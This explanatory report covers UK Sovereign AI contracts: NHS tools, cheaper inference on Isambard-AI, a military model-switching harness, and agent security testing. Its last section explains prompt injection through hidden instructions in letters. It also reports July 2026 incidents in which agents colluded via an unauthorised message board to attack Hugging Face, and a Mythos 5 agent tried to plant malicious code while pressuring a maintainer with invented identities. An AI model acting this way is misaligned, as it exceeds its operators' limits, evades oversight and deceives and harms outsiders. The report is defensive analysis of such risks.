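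Some tools also lead to extra care more directly than note-taking does. Gill told the Lords committee that Mid and South Essex NHS Foundation Trust had used AI to analyse patient data and offer alternative bookings, which contributed to a fall of nearly one-third in missed appointments. She did not describe a comparison group, so other changes at the trust may explain part of the fall.

When a patient keeps an appointment, the hospital uses staff and a room it is already paying for. Suppose patients at a clinic miss 60 of every 1,000 appointments. Cutting that by a third would raise the number kept from 940 to 960, or by 2.1%. That would meet the 2% target in that clinic for a year, before counting the cost of the software.

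Follow-up appointments are another large opportunity. NHS trusts provided about 53 million of them in 2024/25 at a cost of £9 billion, or roughly £170 each. At that average, avoiding 12,000 appointments, or about one in every 4,500, would pay for a £2 million contract. The saving would be real only if hospitals spent less or used the time for other patients.

Buckinghamshire Healthcare NHS Trust already uses AI for some follow-ups. Three weeks after uncomplicated cataract surgery, an automated assistant called Dora phones patients to ask about symptoms, answer common questions and find out whether they want surgery on the other eye. Staff use the patients' answers to decide who needs to be seen. O'Mahony reported that most patients found Dora simple and convenient, but did not say how much staff time it saved.

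Dora's task is narrow, repetitive and easy to pass to a human when something seems wrong. Coordinating the care of a frail patient with several illnesses is much harder, because the information is spread across different organisations and a mistake may go unnoticed for longer. A first NHS contract would be more likely to show a clear gain if it covered a task closer to Dora's, but it might fall well short of the system-wide savings that Sovereign AI wants.

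To reach that scale, a successful tool would have to spread to other trusts. The 10 Year Health Plan included an "innovator passport", due by 2026, to stop NHS organisations from repeating an assessment that another had already done properly. The government also planned to buy productivity-improving products once, at national level, and offer them to the whole service.

In *Broken NHS innovation system losing opportunities to ease NHS pressure* (2026), published on 26 November, the Lords Science and Technology Committee concluded that the NHS has plenty of innovations but struggles to adopt those that work. It blamed unclear accountability and poor funding arrangements, and called for national commissioning, protected budgets for adopting new technology and a named person responsible for innovation in each trust.

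## How would the compute contract make AI cheaper for government?

The computing competition already has a winner, unlike the NHS one. Doubleword, a London company that specialises in running AI models cheaply, plans to get more output from each computer, so that each piece of output costs the government less.

The competition covers much more than this contract. Sovereign AI invited firms to test new hardware or software that makes public AI computing more efficient, including systems that combine different kinds of chip. A firm could propose a new processor, a faster network or software that distributes work better. The competition's two partners, the business department and ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab, want the results to help expand the AI Research Resource and lower its users' costs.

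### The AI Research Resource

Academics, public researchers and smaller firms can apply for time on the AI Research Resource. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn at the University of Cambridge has 1,024 Intel chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The government has promised to increase total capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Part of the increase should come from a £750 million machine with several types of chip, due to start operating in 2030, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*.

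Isambard-AI already wastes little energy. Cooling adds only about 6% to the power its computers use, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The machine draws less than 5 megawatts (McIntosh-Smith, 2024), which is under one kilowatt per chip, or about 23p an hour at an assumed electricity price of 25p per kilowatt-hour. Buying and housing the chips usually costs more than powering them, so the best way to make AI cheaper is to have each chip do more work.

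### The Scaling Inference Lab

The Scaling Inference Lab tests new AI hardware in complete working systems. CommonAI, a non-profit-style company, runs the lab, which has £50 million from ARIA and £20 million from the business department. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) describes a plan for the lab to build a new experimental rack (a cabinet of connected computers) every six months, each with one unproven technology. Users then run AI models on the rack, and the lab compares the results with those from commercial systems.

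The lab tests whole systems because a better component may make little difference to the system's overall performance. Suppose arithmetic takes 40% of the time a system spends on each request, and moving data takes the other 60%. A chip that does arithmetic twice as fast would cut the total time to 80% of the original, so the system would be only 1.25 times as fast.

Four projects are under way. Quettaflop AI is testing whether cheaper and older GPUs can do useful work together, and Callosum is assigning different parts of a job to different kinds of chip. Oriole Networks is using light to connect chips, and Lumai is using it to do calculations. Sovereign AI owns shares in Callosum. If Callosum bid in this competition, both the investor and the testing partner would already have ties to it.

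### What Doubleword will provide

Doubleword's project uses software on existing chips, so the government can test it without waiting for new hardware. Over 18 months, the company will give the government access to leading open-weight AI models on computers in the UK. Wraight, citing Doubleword's announcement, reported that the company calls the project His Majesty's Token Service and will test it first on the AI Research Resource.

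A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine how it responds, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the parameters, and inference uses them to answer a request, so the cost of inference recurs every time someone uses the model.

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one. In English, 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 words. A model can read all the tokens in a request more or less at once, but normally writes its answer one token at a time.

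Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and usually charges for each token. A department that uses an open-weight model can therefore choose who runs it, and a company that runs it more efficiently can charge less.

UK departments already use AI both through outside services and on their own systems. In November 2025 DSIT published a contract for access to models through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models (*API Access OpenRouter*, 2025). A few months earlier, a data scientist at the former Department for Business and Trade described running models on the department's own systems (Lambert, *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, 2025). Doubleword's service could save each department from setting up and tuning its own.

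### How software lowers the cost

The cost of output depends on what a processor costs per hour and how many tokens it produces in that hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000

In this invented example, a processor costs £2 an hour, whether or not it is busy.

Batching requests lets a processor serve more users at once. To generate each token, the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose this limits it to 50 tokens a second for a single request. If it handles 20 requests together, it can read the parameters once and use them to generate a token for each request. It produces 1,000 tokens a second in total, and each user still gets 50. The gains shrink once the arithmetic becomes the slow part or the processor runs out of memory.

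Answers vary in length, so a simple batch leaves some of the processor idle until the longest answer is finished. Continuous batching replaces each finished request with a new one. Doubleword's *Inference Built For Efficiency At Every Level of the Stack* lists this among the company's methods.

As a model processes a request, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it does not have to reprocess all the earlier text each time it generates a token. Requests that begin with the same text can share the stored results for that text.

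For example, a department might check 1,000 letters of 500 tokens each against the same 10,000-token policy document. If the model processes the document again for every letter, it processes 10.5 million input tokens in total. If it stores and reuses its results for the document, it processes only 510,000, or about 95% fewer. The total cost falls by less than that because the model still has to generate 1,000 separate answers. Doubleword also reorders its queue so that requests with text in common run close together, before the stored results are replaced.

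Government could make AI cheaper by running less urgent work at night, when officials need few answers. A processor that is busy for only eight hours a day costs three times as much per token as one that is busy all day and night. A department could use the quiet hours to summarise old case files or sort consultation responses. Doubleword already sells a service for this kind of work, with deadlines of one hour or 24 hours, as its *Inference, for Every Use Case* describes.

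The table shows the effect on the processor in the example.

| How the processor runs | Tokens per second when busy | Hours busy per day | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 50 | 24 | £11.11 |
| 20 requests together | 1,000 | 24 | £0.56 |
| Three times the throughput | 3,000 | 24 | £0.19 |
| Three times the throughput, idle at night | 3,000 | 8 | £0.56 |

Tripling the throughput cuts the cost from £0.56 to £0.19, but leaving the processor idle for 16 hours a day cancels the entire saving. Doubleword therefore needs both fast software and enough government work to keep its processors busy.

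### The threefold gain on Isambard-AI

Doubleword tripled the efficiency of inference on Isambard-AI in 2026, after becoming one of the first six start-ups to receive free time on the AI Research Resource. Its chief technology officer, Fergus Finn, explained how in *Throughputmaxxing*. The test used four of Isambard-AI's chips and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model with 284 billion parameters.

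Finn started with vLLM, a popular free program for running AI models. Its developers had no recommended settings for a group of four of these chips, so Finn adapted the ones for eight similar chips. Two changes produced most of the gain.

The original settings split each request across all four chips. This suits many models, but DeepSeek's design compresses the stored computation into a form that is hard to divide, so each chip had to keep a full copy. Finn instead had each chip store the computation only for its own requests, which left room for more requests at once.

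Finn's other change was to the arithmetic. DeepSeek supplies most of the parameters as 4-bit numbers, which Isambard-AI's chips cannot multiply directly, so the original software converted them to 16-bit numbers. After fixing faults in another company's code, Finn switched to 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process about twice as fast.

| Setup | Output tokens per second on four chips | Gain | Cost per million tokens at £2 per chip-hour |
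|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted vLLM settings | 5,856 | – | £0.38 |
| Separate requests on each chip | 12,802 | 2.2 times | £0.17 |
| With 8-bit arithmetic as well | 17,634 | 3.0 times | £0.13 |

This is a real gain from software alone, but the starting point was fairly easy to beat. Finn quoted a research paper in which vLLM ran about four times as fast as a basic program with default settings, and up to 11.5 times as fast after a simple automated search for better ones. A department with skilled engineers would probably not have kept the original settings for long. Finn published the new settings and the corrected code, so other teams with similar chips can copy them.

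The test used artificial requests, each with 1,024 tokens of random text and an answer of exactly 1,024 tokens. In government work, the input and output often differ in length. A summary, for example, might turn 20,000 tokens into 300. The random requests also had no text in common, so the test left out any savings from sharing stored computation between requests.

Random text also cannot show whether the answers stayed as good. Finn argued that the quality should hold because DeepSeek trained the model to work with 8-bit arithmetic. That is a good reason to expect little change, but a department should still check the answers on its own work.

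### Requests that need an immediate answer

The test measured the chips' total output, not how quickly they answered each person. With the original settings, 2,048 requests shared 5,856 tokens a second, or just under three each, so an answer of about 770 words took around six minutes. If the final version handled between 2,000 and 2,800 requests at once, the same answer would take two to three minutes.

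That is fine for sorting consultation responses overnight. It might also be tolerable for an official reading the answer as it appears, because the text would arrive at about reading speed. It would be too slow for a telephone assistant, or for an AI agent that must finish one step before starting the next.

A faster service would handle fewer requests at once, so much of the threefold gain would probably disappear. Finn calculated that 16-bit arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only in batches of more than about 1,300. Below that, memory is the bottleneck, and switching to 8-bit arithmetic helps little. Giving each chip its own requests also helps most when memory is full. With only a few requests, having all four chips work on each one can be quicker.

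New hardware may help more with urgent requests. Researchers in Edinburgh got answers ten times faster from very large chips made by the American company Cerebras than from a cluster of 16 GPUs, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Chip and software breakthrough makes AI ten times faster*. The chips were also up to twice as energy-efficient. A government service could use hardware like this for urgent work and cheaper GPUs for the rest. This is one reason the competition's organisers are interested in mixing different kinds of chip.

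### The 50% target

Doubleword aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output, but the Cabinet Office did not give the starting cost when it announced the contract. If the starting point is the original setup on Isambard-AI, Doubleword has already beaten the target, because tripling the throughput of the same chips cuts the cost per token by two thirds.

The target is much harder to meet if it is measured from Doubleword's improved version. The company would have to raise the output of four chips from 17,634 to about 35,000 tokens a second. In Finn's measurements, the chips took about 78 milliseconds to add one token to every answer in a batch. Cutting the three slowest steps to the minimum times Finn estimated would reduce this to about 39 milliseconds, which would only just meet the target. Doubleword could also save money by spreading the work over more chips or keeping the chips busier.

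A third possibility is to compare the service's cost with what departments now pay for commercial models. That would be the most useful comparison for a budget, but the saving would depend partly on the supplier's profit margin and on which model each department uses. A fair comparison would also have to include a price for Isambard-AI's computing time, because taxpayers have paid for the machine and treating its time as free would make any service look cheap.

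### Comparing open and closed models

As part of the project, Doubleword will help government compare open models with closed ones hosted overseas on real government work. Wraight reported that the comparison will cover performance, cost, speed and energy use. The comparison could be worth more to departments than the cheaper tokens, because the cost of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished job.

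Suppose a caseworker uses AI to write a 2,000-token summary. An open model at £0.19 per million tokens costs about 0.04p, while a closed model at an assumed £8 per million costs 1.6p. But if the open model's mistakes take the caseworker one extra minute to correct, at a staff cost of £30 an hour, they add 50p and make the open model much more expensive overall.

The result changes for an AI agent that uses 5 million tokens to check a large set of records. The open model costs about £1 and the closed one £40, so the saving could pay for more than an hour of extra corrections. Departments will probably want to use both kinds, and a good trial would show which jobs suit each. The trial should also measure how many tokens each model uses, because some models write much more than others to reach the same answer.

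### Would total spending fall?

A department's bill is the cost per token multiplied by the number of tokens it uses. If the cost per token halves, the bill stays the same when use doubles and rises by half when use triples.

Use is likely to grow. AI agents consume so many tokens that running them on commercial services can quickly become too expensive for research laboratories, according to Lab Manager's *Argonne National Laboratory Launches Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*. Argonne, a US government laboratory, runs its own shared service for this reason among others. Researchers from at least eight other national laboratories already use it, as the laboratory's computing centre, ALCF, reported. Doubleword expects growth too. It introduces itself on its website by asking *What becomes possible when inference is 100x cheaper?*

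The project could succeed even if the government's AI bill rose. If a department can afford to have AI read all 100,000 responses to a consultation instead of a sample of 5,000, it may make a better decision. But ministers could not describe the lower cost per token as a saving if the total bill had risen.

With a 50% cut in costs, the £2 million contract would pay for itself through savings alone if it covered output that would otherwise have cost £4 million. At £0.56 per million tokens, that is about 7.2 trillion tokens, or what 228 of the processors in the earlier example would produce in a year of nonstop work. Isambard-AI has so many chips that 228 is only about 4% of them, so this is achievable if departments move a lot of work to the service. The contract would break even on far fewer tokens if the service replaced commercial models that cost several pounds per million tokens.

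On the AI Research Resource, the benefit would be more computing rather than a smaller bill, because the machines cost almost the same however much they produce. Demand is high. Start-ups asked Sovereign AI for more than 67 million GPU hours in three months, while all of Isambard-AI's chips running without a break would provide about 48 million a year. In June 2026 the AI minister also announced funding to give open-source developers access to computing (Saran, 2026, *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI*). Doubleword's methods would help these users run models, but not train them.

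If the trial succeeds, the government will also have to decide where to run the service. The AI Research Resource is for research and development, and its fast-track route for small firms covers only products that are not yet on sale. A service that officials rely on every day would probably need different access rules or other computers. It might also need new software, because Doubleword tuned its code for the chips in Isambard-AI. Newer Nvidia chips can process 4-bit numbers directly, so they would not need the workaround that produced the last part of the threefold gain.

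## What is the defence contract meant to build?

Arondite's £3.1 million project, Sovereign Harness, is for software that lets the armed forces run AI models from different suppliers and replace one without rebuilding the systems that use it. Arondite has to make the models work on ships, in vehicles and with troops on foot, whereas Doubleword is trying to make models cheaper to run on public supercomputers.

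### What the Ministry of Defence asked for

The ministry wants AI that is open, secure and modular, according to Sovereign AI's description of the competition. It must run on military vehicles and craft, at sites in the field, and on equipment that soldiers carry into close combat. It must also work at every level of secrecy and in places with no connection to a central network. The description mentions "critical gaps" in the use of AI at the edge, meaning on or near the equipment that collects the data.

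"Modular" means the armed forces can replace one part, such as the AI model, and keep the rest. "Open" probably refers to technical standards that any supplier can follow, since open-source software appears in the description only for the competition on AI agents.

The ministry also has a high tolerance for immature technology, so even a project at readiness level 4, the scheme's minimum, could suit it.

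### Why AI is harder to run in the field

Troops in the field may have to use a smaller and less capable model than a data centre can run. A patrol has only batteries and whatever it can carry, without a data centre's mains power, cooling, fast network and on-site engineers. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, which a powerful laptop can hold. The 284-billion-parameter model that Doubleword tested would need about 142 gigabytes at the same precision.

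Military units in the field cannot count on reaching a larger AI model elsewhere, because an enemy may jam the radio link or the unit may stay silent to avoid giving away its position. Downloading a 15-gigabyte model over a one-megabit-per-second link would also take about 33 hours, so most units would have to load new models before leaving base.

Defence systems also have to work with worse data than office systems do. LASR's *Human in the loop (HITL)*, an article on AI security in defence, warns that military AI has to cope with manipulation, false signals and degraded data. An office system may receive a badly scanned form, but usually nobody is trying to deceive it.

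Secrecy also adds work. The UK classifies government information as Official, Secret or Top Secret, and generally keeps the higher levels on separate networks, so engineers may have to install and approve the same model several times. They also cannot freely copy an error report from a secret network to the supplier's office.

### What Cobalt does

Sovereign Harness adds two AI capabilities to Cobalt, a platform that connects sensors, drones and other machines from different manufacturers so that one person can control several at once. UKTN's *AI defence startup from ex-Army officer raises £9m* (2025) reports that an early use was minefield clearance, in which autonomous machines work together to find and disarm mines.

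The Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and the Army's 16 Air Assault Brigade already use Cobalt. The navy's latest deal will put Cobalt on systems across the Commando Force, an amphibious force of Royal Marines, and bring all its sensors, autonomous machines and data feeds into one system. The Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026) says Norwegian units will test Cobalt with the commandos on future deployments.

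The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), an article on cyber defence, defines a harness as everything around an AI model that shapes how people use it, including its tools, data, controls and working environment. The definition fits military systems equally well. The Cabinet Office says Arondite's contract will let defence switch between models from a wide range of suppliers without replacing the systems underneath.

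### Taskforce RAID

The project is part of work led by Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery). Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, announced the taskforce in June 2026. It has £100 million from the government's Defence Investment Plan and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces.

The taskforce began with four problems, which Sir Richard Knighton, the current chief, set out in a speech at its launch:

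- combining intelligence from many sources
- building a picture of radio and other electromagnetic signals on the battlefield
- automating the planning of operations
- controlling swarms of drones

Knighton (2026) said in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* that the taskforce could skip standard recruitment processes and sign contracts without several layers of approval. Days later, Coulter (2026) reported in *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?* that founders and investors in defence companies doubted the government could move so quickly.

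The taskforce's web page, *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, defines success as "operational advantage delivered, not technology demonstrated". The procurement scheme requires less, since a firm can complete a research contract by showing whether its technology works.

### How to change a model without rebuilding the system

The armed forces have two main reasons to want this: models improve quickly, and a supplier can withdraw one without warning. Knighton argued that the military must update its assumptions about AI every six months. Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses wrong dependency* reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block two models for everyone except US nationals, and that the company shut both down worldwide. A customer with another model already connected could have kept working.

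The usual solution is to put a layer of software between the applications and the models. Suppose an officer wants a summary of the last hour's drone reports. A typical layer would handle the request like this:

1. The officer's planning application sends the request to the layer in a fixed format, without naming a model.
2. The layer checks what the officer may see and which models have approval to handle that information.
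3. It chooses a model, perhaps a large one in a data centre if the link is working and a small one on the vehicle if not.
4. It adds the drone reports and converts the request into the format that the chosen model needs.
5. It checks the answer, converts it back into the fixed format and records which model produced it.

To add a model, engineers write one connector for the conversions in steps 4 and 5, then change the settings for step 3. The planning application stays the same because it communicates only with the layer. The security technologist Bruce Schneier describes similar routing between expensive frontier models and cheaper local ones in *Why an AI Harness May Matter More Than the Latest Model* (2026).

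A shared layer saves more connectors as the number of applications grows. Connecting five applications directly to four models takes 20 connectors, while connecting them through the layer takes nine, one for each application and each model. Adding a fifth model would take five more connectors without the layer and one with it.

Switching models would still take work, because instructions that suit one model may work poorly with another, and a better model may need more memory than a vehicle has. The ministry would depend less on any one model supplier but more on Arondite, whose layer would connect everything. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, recommends contract terms that guarantee continuity and let the ministry move its data and models to another supplier.

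### What the ministry must test again

A new model can connect perfectly and still give worse answers. In this invented example, two models identify vehicles in 1,000 test images.

| Test images | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in clear conditions | 855 (95%) | 891 (99%) |
| 100 in snow | 90 (90%) | 70 (70%) |
| All 1,000 | 945 (94.5%) | 961 (96.1%) |

The new model does better on average, but commandos in northern Norway would be safer with the old one. So the ministry has to repeat its tests for each task and setting in which troops will use the model.

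It also has to measure the model's speed and power use on the actual equipment, and check whether false data can mislead it. A commercial model may refuse legitimate military requests that its predecessor accepted. Operators also need time with the new model, because they may have learned which of the old model's answers to distrust. The connections to radios and sensors should need much less testing if the layer keeps them separate from the model.

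The ministry's AI directive, JSP 936, requires continuing checks whenever somebody modifies a model. It also requires tests at and beyond the limits of the conditions the system was designed for. CSIS found that the rules on monitoring and modified models had not yet become concrete contract terms. It also noted that a system can fail after six months in use even if nobody changes it, because enemies adapt and conditions shift.

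The ministry can do some of this testing in the AI Model Arena, which tries out models in realistic missions with varied and hostile inputs. A Ministry of Defence (2026) tender notice required suppliers to register with the arena before entering a competition that autumn, and allowed less than four weeks for the first stage. CSIS wants the government to make the arena permanent and use its results to monitor models after troops start using them.

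Testing could become the slowest part of changing a model. If a better model comes out every six months and approval takes three months, troops will be using one that is between three and nine months old. Cutting approval to one month would reduce the range to between one and seven months. Arondite's layer can shorten the engineering work, but not the time needed to test whether a model is safe to use.

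### Was Arondite a newcomer?

Arondite is a young company, but it already had experience in defence. Will Blyth, a former Army officer, and Rob Underhill, an engineer, founded it in December 2023. It raised £9 million in 2025, and that December it partnered with Babcock, a large defence contractor, to develop autonomous systems for navies (Biggs, 2025, *Arondite and Babcock partner to move the British Royal Navy closer*). According to *Britain Bought the Glue* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), Arondite valued its Commando Force deal at roughly £6 million. That is about twice what it will get from the scheme.

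The award does little to bring in newcomers. The ministry had said it would accept immature technology, but the first winner is extending a product that troops already use.

There are good practical reasons for that choice. Cobalt already connects to military equipment, so Arondite can test new features with experienced users. A newcomer might spend much of its contract getting security clearance and access to data. Arondite, with 80 employees, is also still small in a market where ten suppliers take 39% of the ministry's procurement budget.

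The government argues that promising firms need help to grow as well as to get started. In the Cabinet Office's announcement, Healey said that defence spending should equip the armed forces and boost British business. The Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, said the government had a record of investing early in companies that became global players. A parliamentary report had called the UK's defence AI sector underdeveloped and in need of the ministry's help, according to Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield*.

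A research contract can also pay for work that an ordinary sale does not. The navy is paying to put Cobalt into use, and may have had no reason to fund a way of swapping models that other parts of the armed forces could also use.

Arondite may not have needed this contract to grow. Its forecast for staff numbers did not change between 12 November, when the navy deal became public, and the government's announcement of the new award three weeks later. Arondite may already have known by 12 November that it had won. But it also plans to spend £35 million in Norway over five years. That is £7 million a year, more than twice the value of the whole contract.

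### Human responsibility for military decisions

The ministry describes Cobalt as a tool for planning and coordination, but software that selects what a commander sees can influence a decision to fire without suggesting a target.

UK policy holds humans, not machines, accountable for decisions, especially those about lethal force. Knighton said in June that the armed forces would not compromise on this, and promised "context appropriate" human involvement in AI systems. That phrase lets the amount of involvement vary, so it does not guarantee that a person will examine every suggestion closely.

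The campaign group Drone Wars argues that faster targeting erodes human oversight and accountability. Its *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* is about Project Asgard, an Army programme that uses AI to speed up soldiers' decisions, not about Arondite. Computer Weekly reported that the group's director, Chris Cole, when told of other military AI contracts, predicted that faster targeting would inevitably kill more civilians.

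The objection applies to Cobalt to the extent that Cobalt also speeds up decisions, which is one of its main selling points. An officer who receives 200 suggestions an hour instead of 20 has 18 seconds to consider each one instead of three minutes, but is just as accountable for the result.

In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), Iain Overton of the charity Action on Armed Violence criticises military AI more widely for secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. Secrecy is hard to avoid in defence, but it means outsiders cannot easily check whether the ministry follows its own testing rules.

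The ministry's record with AI in office work is not entirely reassuring. Thomas (2026) found through a freedom of information request that it leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information and does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents (*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). Weapons and operational systems are subject to stricter rules, but their users have less time to check an answer.

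Knighton's speech, given before the Arondite award, contains the ministry's general reply to such criticism. He argued that enemies will use AI without the same ethical limits, and that armed forces that adopt it too slowly will lose. He also announced an advisory group that would include experts on ethics, but said the armed forces should be prepared to run greater risks where the opportunity is greater, which makes independent testing more important.

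Sovereign Harness could make accountability easier if it records which model produced each answer, what data the model received and who approved the result. It could also block unapproved models from sensitive tasks. But a record of an officer's approval does not show whether the officer had time to question the model's suggestion. The ministry could test that during the trial by inserting wrong suggestions and counting how many the operators reject at different speeds.

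## What does the competition on AI agent security ask for?

The fourth competition is for ways to judge how risky an AI agent is and to make it safer to use. Sovereign AI runs it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The Cabinet Office has not yet named a winner.

Sovereign AI describes two tasks, and a firm can bid for either or both. The first is to give security chiefs a method for deciding whether to allow a particular agent in a particular setting. The method must be based on evidence and work in day-to-day operations, and ideally it would be automated. It must cover cyber security risks, such as an attacker manipulating the agent, and resilience risks, such as a service stopping because the agent has failed. The second task is to reduce the risk from specific agents through monitoring, controls and the design of the system around them, while letting organisations adopt agents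 quickly.

The risk depends as much on the setting as on the agent. An agent that drafts replies to parking complaints for an official to send can do little damage. The same agent needs much closer scrutiny if a council lets it cancel fines. Because the AI model is the same in both cases, a single safety score for it would not reflect this difference.

Sovereign AI prefers open-source solutions. A hospital or council could use a free tool without a long procurement, and outside experts could check how it works. But attackers could study it too, and published test questions can end up in the training data of the models they are meant to test. The winner would also have less to sell, though it could charge for support or for updating the tests.

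The UK government called the competition "Agent security and resilience testing" when it launched the scheme, while Sovereign AI calls it "Enabling safe AI agent adoption". Testing agents and encouraging their adoption can conflict, because a good test will sometimes show that an organisation should not use an agent. Neither description names an organisation whose agents the winner would test. The winner will need one, since it cannot judge an agent in a specific setting without access to that setting.

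### Why agents are harder to assess than ordinary software

Most ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote, so a tester can read them and expect the same input to give the same result. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* explains that an agent's behaviour depends on an AI model whose outputs are probabilistic. The agent may therefore handle a letter correctly one day and get the same letter wrong the next.

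Small error rates also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will correctly complete a task with 20 independent steps only about 90% of the time.

An agent acts through other systems, such as email, databases and payment software. The damage it can do depends on what those systems allow, so a tester has to examine them as well as the model. Each connection also gives an attacker another way in, according to Information Security Buzz's summary of guidance from the NCSC and its foreign partners.

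One such attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A language model processes its own instructions and the text of a letter as the same kind of input, so it may follow instructions hidden in the letter, whereas a conventional database would only store them.

### An agent that reads letters and updates records

Suppose a council receives 1,000 letters a day from residents about housing support. It gives an agent permission to read the scanned letters, find each resident's record, change the address, income or bank details, and send a standard confirmation.

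| Possible failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The agent updates the record of someone else with the same name | The database rejects a change unless the reference number and date of birth both match |
| A letter contains hidden instructions to redirect payments | The agent can suggest new bank details, but only an official can enter them after contacting the resident |
| The agent reads an income of £180 a week as £180 a month, and the council overpays | The system holds any change that would alter a payment by more than a set amount |
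| The agent opens records that have nothing to do with the letter | Its access covers one matched record and expires after a few minutes |
| A new version of the model makes the same mistake in hundreds of records | The system keeps the old values, limits the number of changes per hour and lets staff stop the agent at once |

Most of these safeguards are outside the AI model. A letter might cause the model to ignore an instruction never to change bank details, but the change would still fail if the database blocked it.

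Checking everything the agent does would take 50 hours of staff time a day, at three minutes a letter. If only 50 letters a day change bank details, checking only those would take two and a half hours. The agent would then handle the other 950 without approval, except for any that the system holds. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, the council would have about one incorrect record a day.

Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many mistakes staff make now, which the council may never have measured. It also depends on who is harmed and how badly. Getting a family's income wrong could leave them short of rent, which is much worse than the nuisance of a wrong postcode.

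### What happened in July 2026

Two incidents that month showed that advanced agents can go far beyond what their operators intended, even when the operators are experts.

In one incident, agents at OpenAI spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, needed two of its staff and an outside researcher to spend six days at OpenAI establishing how the agents had behaved.

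InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that the agents in the incident could cooperate to pursue goals that none could have achieved alone. A firm that assessed agents one at a time could miss this risk. In a public body, for example, a benefits agent and a payments agent might each pass a test but still cause trouble together.

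The other incident happened at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. AISI gave agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, but some of them took action against real people and organisations on the internet, according to its *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it, but that person refused.

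| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. The main effect was disruption, as AISI stopped all related tests, cut off internal access to its most capable models, reviewed every run and began auditing earlier tests. The behaviour started on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. AISI then contained it in about an hour.

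These percentages are a poor guide to what would happen in a council office, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise seem impossible to solve by the intended route. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, and nobody had told any of them to deceive people.

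Public bodies can learn more from how AISI set its controls. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A council could make the same mistake if it replaced the model in a letter-reading agent without reviewing the agent's permissions.

### What the NCSC advises

The NCSC helped to write the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance published in May with agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and use them only for low-risk tasks. It also suggests considering alternatives, including dropping a low-value process. For example, a council that already knows a resident's income from another source could stop asking for the letter.

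In its own advice that month, the NCSC expected agents to be most useful for repetitive, well-understood and low-risk tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Reading letters is repetitive and well understood, but changing what a family receives is not low-risk.

The NCSC published more detailed interim advice on 20 August, after the July incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported that formal guidance is still in preparation and will replace it. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, gives a fuller account. Organisations should first decide how much independence an agent needs, then choose between three levels of human oversight:

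- a person approves each action before the agent takes it
- a person watches the agent and can step in
- the agent works without human review

The council in the example would use the first level for bank details and the second for most other changes.

The NCSC also wants every agent to work in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which systems it can reach. Each agent should have its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of staff, and only the permissions its task requires. Organisations should protect the logs from alteration and be able to halt the agent immediately. They may want to run the agent only during office hours at first, when more people are watching, and extend to nights and weekends once the controls have worked.

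This advice is sensible, and much of it is ordinary computer security. But a security chief cannot use it to work out how much each control reduces the risk or when an agent is safe enough to use, so two councils could follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions about the same product. The competition is an attempt to fill that gap, which the agencies behind the May guidance acknowledge. Information Security Buzz reported that, until standards and security tools improve, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience and the ability to undo mistakes over efficiency.

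### The limits of present testing

Rare failures are hard to find by testing. If the council's agent makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 letters, a trial of 1,000 letters has a 90% chance of missing it. In live use, the mistake would occur about once every ten days. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the council would need to test about 30,000 letters without a serious mistake.

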